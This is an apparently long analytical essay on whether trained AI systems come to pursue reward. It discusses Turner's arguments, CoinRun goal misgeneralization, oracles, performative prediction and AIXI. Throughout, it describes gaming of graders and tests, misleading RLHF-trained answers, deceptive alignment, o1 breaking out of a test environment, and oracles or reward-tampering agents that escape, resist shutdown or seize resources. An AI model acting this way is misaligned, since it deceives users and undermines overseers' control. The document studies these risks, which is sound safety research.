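Turner replied that the prediction about motives was only half of his essay, and that calling reward an "objective", as the 2019 paper does, encourages the mistake he was trying to correct. Van Merwijk saw this as a dispute about terminology, since he and his coauthors had always understood that training reinforces what the model already does. Hubinger is right that the basic distinction appears in the 2019 paper. Turner added a prediction that the agent's main goal usually won't be reward, and an account of how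 reward produces other goals.

The earlier paper also gives more weight to what it calls deceptive alignment, a possibility that matters for language models. A deceptively aligned model learns what its training rewards and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Ngo raised a related objection to Turner. He argued that if capable agents are likely to value reward as a means, that is some reason to think they could come to value it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways.

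### The coin-collecting agent

The best early evidence that agents learn correlates of reward comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. The agents were small networks that saw only the screen's pixels, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

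During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Further tests indicated that it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall.

The coin is often on the agent's route, so a success rate alone can mislead. The follow-up paper *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small difference may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it.

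Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape had predicted reward equally well, so something about the network or the training algorithm must have favored color. Turner is right that training can select equally strongly for several correlates of reward, but an agent may still be much more likely to learn one than another. They trained another agent in mazes where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned reward. When keys were plentiful, it collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it didn't need the extras.

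These results support Turner's claim that an agent can earn high reward throughout training yet learn to pursue something else. They are much weaker evidence for his prediction about reward itself. The game had no button for the agent to press, and the coin was just another object on the screen that was associated with reward. None of these agents had to choose between reward and the task while knowing what reward was.

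Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere. So occasional failures of a false correlate during training can quickly teach an agent not to rely on it, but they don't always. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

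### Small gaps and large ones

Christiano answered the argument from correlates by saying that reward and the task never match perfectly. An agent might learn to pursue the task instead of reward if the two agreed in every situation it met, but he called this an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, could see how an AI might learn to care about the task if reward and task diverged only when the AI seized control of its reward, but he found this less plausible if small deviations were always present. A model trained on human feedback, for example, can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate highest.

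Suppose the trainer's view of one trash can is partly blocked, so the trainer misses one in twenty pieces of trash put there. A robot that cares only about trash would earn an average reward of 0.95 per piece at that can. A robot that cares about the button would carry everything to a can in plain view and earn 1 per piece. Turner's argument requires the two robots to stay tied, but training would favor the second a little each day.

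But a robot can close this gap without any concept of reward by learning to prefer the visible can, which is just one more habit that exploits one more correlate of reward. Thinking about what the trainer will reward becomes more useful when there are many different gaps, because one general strategy can then replace a long list of habits. Turner had noticed something similar. He wrote that if an agent trains on everything from mazes to sonnets, all the tasks may strengthen thinking about reward, while each task strengthens its specialized thinking only in a narrow context. He added that training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

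Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI would acquire motives, pointed out that slightly higher reward isn't decisive either. Regularization, which covers methods that keep a network simple or close to its starting point, could favor a policy that earns a little less. Researchers have since built formal models of this competition for agents graded by tests. Finnveden's description fits the large and varied set of imperfectly graded tasks used to train modern language models better than Turner's does, though neither shows how strong the resulting interest in reward will be.

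### Choosing what to try

Byrnes also defended part of Turner's conclusion. He argued that after its first few successes, a robot might come to want the trash put away, or the reward, or both, and that it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the trash put away and is capable enough to understand its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where reward and the task diverge, since experiencing them would change what it wants. People avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. A learner that explored perfectly would eventually destroy itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head, so designers will presumably let a capable agent decide what to try. Byrnes still preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

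Filan wrote a version of this story for an AI trained on human approval, and Turner endorsed it as describing his view. The AI first learns to be honest and kind because this wins approval. Later it becomes able to trick people, and it realizes that succeeding would win approval and make it more likely to trick people again. Because it already cares about being honest, it avoids doing so. Filan had doubts, because a complicated training environment should also teach an agent to try new things in case they turn out well, and that habit could lead it to manipulate people. Turner replied that experience would refine the habit into trying new things that don't threaten the agent's current values. He called this plausible but said he wasn't very confident that it would carry over from people to AI.

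Byrnes and Finnveden seem to disagree partly because they have different gaps in mind. The button is a large gap, and the robot can avoid it by staying away. But the robot can't avoid the trainer's small and constant mistakes, which affect its rewards from the first day, long before it could understand how they change it. A language model in training also has little control over what it tries. Developers choose the questions, and the model can avoid a rewarded answer only by making that answer very improbable. Deliberate avoidance could therefore help explain why a model doesn't tamper with its reward, but it is less likely to stop a model from learning what its graders like.

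Turner had asked for a detailed account of how a reward optimizer could arise, and the computer engineer Wei Dai offered one. Suppose the agent receives its reward as an input. If it is curious, it will notice that the reward depends on its behavior, and it may ask whether it should try to increase it. Even if it answers no, the training algorithm might find that a small change toward yes would raise the reward. Pope objected that a policy-gradient algorithm can't look ahead in this way, and that there is no gradient toward an answer the agent never gives.

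Pope is right about an agent whose probability of answering yes is practically zero. But if the agent answers yes even occasionally, and acts on it successfully, the reward will strengthen that answer just as it strengthened the accidental button press. Dai thought the outcome was likely enough to deserve attention, though not certain. Turner agreed that his original wording was exaggerated and said he would edit it.

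### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner returned to the question on December 19, 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. By then, language models had become known for exploiting the tests that graded their code, and people were asking him whether this proved him wrong. He thinks the confusion goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two different things. The first is an AI trying to raise its reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. The second, which Turner calls specification gaming, includes writing the expected outputs of a test directly into a program. His 2022 prediction was about the first, and he describes the behavior seen so far as basically pure specification gaming.

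That description is hard to reconcile with the same essay's claim that nobody can reliably test why an AI took a particular action. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward might be using the word loosely, repeating text about AI from its training data, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. If nobody can tell which, the examples don't refute Turner's prediction or do much to confirm it.

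Turner now divides the 2022 essay into three claims, all of which he still holds. The first two are that reward isn't an agent's target by definition and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. The third is a prediction that systems trained with reinforcement learning won't primarily try to optimize their reward signal. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never edited its own reward function. But he considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could become a reward optimizer.

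The main change is that Turner no longer endorses his argument about early training. He had argued that reward could become a system's primary goal only if thoughts about reward were present early, and that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward. But a language model has already read about reward, so it may begin reinforcement learning with the thoughts that his second pizza eater had, which training could then strengthen. The second step of the robot argument therefore fails for such models. A model that starts out able to think about either the task or the grader could come to pursue either one, depending on which thoughts lead to higher-scoring answers and how often the model has them.

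He gives two more reasons for the change. Models may have learned from their training data that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may act accordingly once they regard themselves as smart AIs. He also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a trained system that meets three conditions:

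- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses reward more than 70 percent of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

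A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the behavior didn't come from stories about AI. That evidence could come from a replication on a model trained without any text about AI, a reliable method of removing stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or a credible analysis that traces the behavior to reinforcement learning alone.

The condition about influencing the signal makes the test harder to meet than Turner's original definition of a reward optimizer, which required only that an agent reliably choose reward over the task. If the o3 checkpoint had followed its grader rather than the user across a wide range of tasks, it would meet the 2022 definition but probably not the 2025 conditions, because it did not try to interfere with the grader.

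Some people who agree with Turner's basic point still expect models to seek reward. Olli Järviniemi wrote an admiring review of *Reward is not the optimization target* and later added that he considered reward-seeking very likely. In a reply to Turner's 2025 essay, one commenter argued that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the grader rewards than to what people intend. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but thought more capable models with the same tendency might be unsafe for much the same reasons as true reward optimizers.

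Another commenter questioned whether the difference matters, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Others replied that models that keep learning after release may well have one, and that the difference affects which precautions make sense, because securing the reward function would matter more if a model were a true reward optimizer. The boundary of the reward mechanism also isn't always clear. The commenters discussed an AI that was asked to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One of them classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would put the trick outside the reward mechanism, but conceded that there are probably edge cases.

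## A question-answerer graded right or wrong

Turner's robot could cross a room and press a button. A model that only answers questions can do much less, so some researchers have hoped that such a system, which they call an oracle, would be safe. The old fear is that an oracle would still be dangerous because of what it would do to be right more often.

Suppose a question-answering model has the goal of answering every question it will ever receive accurately. It would always have a reason to become more accurate. Even when multiplying 17 by 24, it has a tiny chance of error, and a second computer could check the result, so it would have a reason to acquire a second computer and then a third. It would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, which would end its run of correct answers. It would score better on easy questions, so it would have a reason to steer users toward them. If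 the questions are about the future, it could also make its answers true by changing what happens. Nick Bostrom raised the problems of easy questions and a controlled future in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an extreme version, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

All of this depends on the question-answerer having the goal in the first place. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume something like it. Their oracle maximizes reward, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape, and escaping brings the highest reward, so any intelligent oracle in this setup escapes. They chose these pessimistic assumptions so that a design that is safe under them would also be safe in easier cases. But the setup can't show that a trained question-answerer would be like this oracle.

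### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The passage, reproduced on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It isn't trying to maximize anything and has no reason to trick a driver, even though someone could fit a utility function to its output. In Karnofsky's terms, a "tool" calculates which action would maximize some quantity and summarizes the calculation for a person, while an "agent" does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

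The example shows that a system can answer well without wanting to be right, but it is less clear how far this extends to language models. Karnofsky's argument covers software in which programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. In his example, someone at Google wrote the display step by hand. In a language model, training shapes the calculation and the summary together. If the reward depends on how much people like the summary, the summary may stop describing the calculation accurately.

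The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that tools are at an economic disadvantage because a person who has to approve every step slows the system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast. Customers also want results more than advice, as drivers want to reach their destination more than they want directions. Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more efficiently. An agent can also choose only to answer, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

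The "want" in Gwern's title refers to a pressure on the people who build these systems. They have since turned answerers into agents, as predicted, but that gives no reason to think that an answerer left alone would start to want accuracy. *Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, comes closer to giving one. It argues that the best plan a tool could find would probably use the tool itself, since the AI is the most capable resource its owner has. Even so, a system could output such a plan without having any stake in whether anyone follows it.

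*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a newer version of the fear, arguing that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Whether this happens to a question-answering model should depend on what its training episodes reward.

### Four things training could install

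An answerer that reliably writes 408 may have learned only a set of procedures, such as multiplying by the tens, multiplying by the units, adding, and putting the result in the box. Its goal may instead be for this answer to be correct, for this answer to be marked correct, or for its accuracy to be high over time, including on questions nobody has asked yet. When the answer key is correct and the model has no tools, all four kinds of model write 408 and earn a reward of 1.

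| What training installed | If the model knows the key says 418 | If it could gain computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Answering procedures with no goal | Writes 408, unless copying a visible key is one of the procedures | Uses it only where a learned procedure does |
| Wanting this answer correct | Writes 408 | Uses it if this question is hard enough to need it |
| Wanting this answer marked correct | Writes 418 | Uses it if it would improve this mark, perhaps to find the key |
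| Wanting high accuracy over time | Writes 408, or 418 if a bad mark would cost it accuracy later | Takes it even when this question doesn't need it |

Episodes with wrong answer keys can separate a goal of being correct from a goal of getting marks, but only if the model can tell which keys are wrong. Suppose one key in fifty has a random, unpredictable misprint. No policy can then average more than 0.98, and truthful answers already reach that score, so training doesn't favor marks over truth. If the model can see the key, it averages 1 by copying it and 0.98 by answering truthfully. Each misprint then shifts the model slightly toward seeking marks, or toward a habit of copying keys.

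Wrong answer keys are less useful for detecting whether a model wants to be accurate over time. A model with that goal might write 418 because it expects a reward of 0 to change its weights and make it less accurate later. A better test is to offer the model extra processors that arrive only after it has submitted its answer, or to let it pick the difficulty of the next question. A model that cares only about its current answer or mark has no use for either. For training to favor the longer-term goal, developers would need episodes in which doing worse on one question helps the model do better on later ones, with a reward that covers them all.

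The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model is following a learned procedure, since a procedure can include checking the work, searching the web or asking for more time. The best test is probably to break the usual procedure, for example by giving the model a calculator that returns a wrong answer, and see whether it finds a remedy it has never practiced. A model whose goal is the right answer should look for one, but large models have practiced so much that it would be hard to show that any remedy was new.

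### Single questions and long episodes

Most of the fear is about models gathering resources, which grading one answer at a time doesn't directly reinforce. Suppose some of the model's eight attempts at 17 times 24 include the sentence "Please give me a second server." The grader checks only the final number, so the sentence doesn't affect the reward, and over many groups of attempts the updates toward and away from it cancel. If an engineer granted the request, the server would arrive after the model had already received its reward. It might make later answers more accurate, but the rewards for those answers would multiply only their own gradients, so the request would get no credit.

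The one resource a model can take within a single answer is more computation, which it gets by writing longer reasoning. If longer reasoning leads to more correct answers, training will favor it. This happened when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, whose answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

Long episodes with tools give an answerer many more ways to raise its reward. Suppose an answerer has a search engine, can run code, and gets ten hard questions and one reward, the share it answers correctly. If it takes the questions in order, it gets each one right with probability 0.6, so its average reward is 0.6. If it instead skips the first question, spends the time building a solver, and answers the other nine with probability 0.9, its average reward is 0.81. Policy-gradient training would strengthen the steps that built the solver, including any that downloaded software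 or claimed more memory. Armstrong and O'Rourke want an oracle's reward to cover only its next output. They warn that an oracle with a reward spread over many questions could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

Training in the ten-question episode may still strengthen a procedure rather than a goal, such as building a solver whenever there is a long list of questions. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Either a goal or a habit of working on any obstacle until it is removed could explain this. For someone worried that the model might take over computers, the distinction matters mainly because a habit is less likely to adapt when people interfere.

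Short episodes don't guarantee that a model won't want computing power. Developers use the same weights for quick answers and long tasks, so a tendency learned in one can turn up in the other. Agents in the CoinRun experiments also learned to pursue something their reward had never singled out. Single-question grading does mean that any wish for computing power would have to come from something other than rewards for getting it.

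### Guessing and persuading

Question-answering models are known to guess when they don't know the answer, which looks like a desire for marks. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such answers to guesses on an exam where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

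Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero, however small it is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is

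$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and should say that it doesn't know.

A model can learn to guess without doing this calculation. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts, four answer "I don't know" and four guess, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38. The guesses total +1.51 and the "I don't know" answers total −1.51, so the model guesses more next time. If each wrong guess loses 3 points, the guesses total −2.53 and the "I don't know" answers total +2.53, so the model learns to abstain. The model doesn't need to want marks to learn either behavior.

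Guessing doesn't reveal which of the four things training installed. A model that wants this answer to be correct will guess, just as one that wants marks will, because "I don't know" can never be the correct date. If the question states a penalty for wrong answers, a model that wants marks should abstain when its confidence is below the threshold for answering, and change its behavior when the threshold changes, while a model that only wants to be correct should keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding stated thresholds to ordinary tests, which would probably make models more honest about what they don't know. If developers also trained on such questions, they would be rewarding models for taking the scoring rule into account, although following a rule printed in the question is different from guessing what a hidden grader prefers.

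The paper has more evidence about tests than about training. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some. Companies compare models on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess, but the paper doesn't measure how much guessing this has caused. Some false answers also come from pretraining, which happens before any answers are graded. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

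Human graders can reward misleading arguments, which are worse than guesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. The reward came from reward models that imitated human judgments. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after training than before, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the reward model built for this task. The model had learned to pick out convenient evidence or make it up. In a similar programming experiment,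 approval rose by 14.3 percentage points.

These results challenge Karnofsky's view that there is no reason to expect a tool's summary to be deceptive. The summaries became misleading because training reinforced the arguments that had scored well, which could happen whether or not the model wanted approval. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the training reward and true correctness.

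The models in that study are now very old, and developers have since moved much of their training to answer keys and tests, where a persuasive argument can't change the grade. But the problem persists, and in 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a current example of misalignment. In experiments published the same year, Højmark and colleagues also varied what a model believed about its grader. Wen and colleagues had not done this, and it is a much more direct way to test whether a model wants to be marked correct.

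### Predictions that change what they predict

Many answerers learn from a loss instead of a reward. A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction was from the truth, and pretraining uses one. *Reward is not the optimization target* covers only policy-gradient methods, but minimizing loss need not become a network's goal any more than maximizing reward does. Prediction also brings a new difficulty, because a published forecast can change the outcome. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely to come true. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about whether a machine that predicts whatever its users ask would learn to make such prophecies.

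In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. If the oracle announces a forecast o, investors react, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o. A forecast of 6 is then wrong, because it leads to a profit of 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5, which makes it a fixed point, a forecast that fulfills itself.

Write R(o) for the outcome that follows forecast o, and suppose that the loss is the squared error. If the outcomes are fixed historical data F, the gradient of the loss with respect to the forecast is 2(o − F). A predictor that took its own influence into account would use the full derivative,

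$$2\,(o - R(o))\,(1 - R'(o))$$

where R′ measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. Ordinary training leaves that term out. It adjusts the forecast to fit the data and gives no credit for adjusting the world to fit the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) accordingly suggests that an AI trained only on historical data may never learn to consider the effects of its predictions, and that it would probably be safer than one that did.

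Even so, ordinary training can produce a self-fulfilling forecast if developers keep retraining on new outcomes. The oracle forecasts 6 and the profit is 7.8. After retraining it forecasts 7.8 and the profit is 8.88, and over many rounds the forecast approaches 10.5. The oracle's forecasts influence the company at every step, but training never rewards the oracle for that influence. Something similar could happen with a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. As the machine learned each new pattern, the person's behavior would become more regular, and it could settle into a routine without anyone having chosen it.

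A predictor with an accuracy goal could even choose among possible futures. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a 1950s result by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. If the outcome lies within a fixed range and responds continuously to the forecast, there is at least one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct once its own effect is included, and there may be several. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a fall in the stock market and is right because the forecast causes a sell-off. A different forecast might also have been right, in which case the model would in effect have chosen the fall.

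Hudson gives a case with no fixed point. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. Any forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent, so no forecast is correct once the hospital acts on it. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that chose the forecast with the best expected score would forecast exactly 70 percent, which is as close as it can get to 90 without triggering the extra care. Nine in ten of these patients would then die because they didn't get the extra care, even though the forecast was as accurate as possible.

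Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to choose forecasts like this even if no gradient passes through the outcome. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might generalize badly from historical data to situations where its forecasts matter. Or companies might drop predictors with poor records and keep the ones that had been right, by whatever means. This last route needs no change to the training algorithm and would be easy to overlook.

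### Taking away the reason to influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of 0. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score for an honest forecast. In the example, the oracle forecasts 6, the profit in a world where nobody hears the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to do this for 26 imaginary companies. Its error fell to zero when the answers were hidden but not when people read them, as it should, since by then the forecasts were describing a world that didn't exist.

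*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of the variables that affect the oracle's reward. The real world isn't one of them, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. Both arguments assume that the oracle pursues its reward. If Turner is right, training might install some other goal, so a reward that would be safe to maximize doesn't guarantee a safe oracle. But the design has a second advantage that doesn't depend on the oracle's goal. Only answers that nobody reads earn reward, so training never rewards an answer for manipulating its readers.

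The design requires an automatic system that can check the answer. When an answer is hidden, the design also requires that nobody ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists again if the forecaster conditions on facts that separate the forecast from the outcome. But a predictor whose goal is a high score may then give false forecasts about the options. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. With honest forecasts, the decision-maker picks the better action and the predictor's expected logarithmic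 score is −0.69. If the predictor instead forecasts that the better action will succeed only a fifth of the time, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The worse action's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract the other predictors' average score from each predictor's score. A more predictable outcome then raises all their scores equally, so the gain cancels. Hudson proves that honest forecasts of the best action are then an equilibrium. In toy experiments, this kind of training could also remove manipulation a model had already learned. The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for large models.

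### Scientist AI and Turner's objection

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a powerful question-answerer designed to have no stake in its answers. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilities for answers. It could help scientists directly, or act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it can answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world, much like a counterfactual oracle.

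Part of their case against current methods is about reward. They describe reinforcement learning as training an AI to maximize its expected future rewards, and say that if the AI can preserve itself and take control of its reward mechanism, doing both is the optimal strategy. Turner objected to this premise in December 2025, naming Bengio as someone who claims that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it produces reward maximizers by definition. The result about optimal strategies describes how a perfect maximizer would behave, but doesn't show that training would produce one.

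The objection is sound, but it removes only part of Bengio's case. The same 2025 paper also uses the CoinRun agent as an example, so it doesn't rely entirely on agents that want reward. It also raises the concern that models could pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating text, which has nothing to do with reward.

The newer version of the proposal starts from a weaker premise, which Turner could accept. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that rewarding outputs for their effects on evaluators creates selection pressure toward outputs that steer the world. They propose "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that happens after the model gives an answer can affect the training run that produced it. Developers train on a fixed dataset and may not even choose between checkpoints by how well their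 predictions turned out, though they may add later events to the dataset for a future model.

The new design also changes what the model learns from. Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its author would, even if the author is lying or mistaken. The new dataset instead records a sentence from a web page as the fact that someone wrote it. Whether the sentence is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the model has to estimate its probability. A user could then ask for the probability that 17 times 24 is 418 and get an answer that doesn't depend on how many people have written that it is.

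Bengio and colleagues grant that a capable system with a lasting goal of accurate prediction might seek resources or try to preserve itself. They argue that training would not reward it for doing so, because nothing the model does to future data can benefit the current run. This is a stricter form of the argument about single-question grading, since it also rules out selecting models by their later success. Both arguments have the same gap, because a goal can arise without a reward that singles it out.

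To close the gap, they offer a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind its guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss, before training has favored any of them. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny share is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The multiplier is expected to be modest because training never rewards harm.

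The inequality is proved, but neither number has been measured, and there are reasons to doubt both estimates. Coordinated errors are rare if each one arises separately, but a single mechanism in a network could produce them all, and such a mechanism may be more common than the number of errors suggests. The coin-flip experiments on Qwen showed that the absence of a reward isn't enough to keep the multiplier small, since training made a behavior much more common without rewarding it. Those runs aren't a direct test of Bengio's design, because they used GRPO and strengthened a habit the model already had.

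Much of the design also remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that the model might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which its explanations would not reveal. Their guarantee covers only the predictor, so someone could still put an honest predictor inside an agent, and the commercial pressure Gwern described gives people a reason to.

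## Systems that search for the highest-scoring answer

Some systems compute or predict a score each time they act and choose whatever scores highest, whereas a network trained by policy gradient acts without looking up any score. Systems of the first kind do optimize a score, so the dispute about them is over how closely trained language models resemble them.

### AIXI

The purest case is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. After each action a, it receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k it chooses

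$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where q is a program that might be generating AIXI's world, U is the computer that runs it, ℓ(q) is its length in bits and m is the last step that counts. The sum on the right covers every program that fits the history, and gives shorter programs more weight. The rest of the formula averages over what might happen and picks the action that leads to the most total reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI more a theory than an algorithm, because a computer can only approach its choices in the limit.

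Suppose AIXI has to multiply 17 by 24 and can see an answer key with a misprint, 418, and that only two programs fit its experience so far. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for the true product. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for whatever the key lists. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If only this question counts, it writes 408. If it then gets a reward of 0, it rules out the shorter program and copies the key from then on. Under plain REINFORCE, a reward of 0 would have changed nothing, but AIXI changes at once because it uses reward as evidence about how to get more.

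Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless it had something like a constant reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no system trained by reinforcement learning comes to resemble AIXI as it improves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats universal AI, the theory that AIXI belongs to, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Both positions could be right. Exhaustive search is the endpoint of chess ability, but people don't get better at chess by searching exhaustively. To apply the conclusion about AIXI to trained systems, someone would have to show that a system can't become very good at getting reward without trying to get it.

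### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for something close to this in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter explain its main example in an article republished by The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent gets that reading as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward equals the number on the paper, it will focus on what the camera reads.

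An agent that plans far ahead gives up little reward by running the test, compared with what it could gain. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, and putting up a paper marked 1 takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. With 1,000 steps left, the agent gives up 0.6 on that step and, if the camera hypothesis is right, gains an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999, or about 400 in total. The test is therefore worthwhile even if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1 percent. With one step left, the agent would give up 0.6 and gain nothing.

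An agent whose learned goal depends on the camera can always do more to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy and would win.

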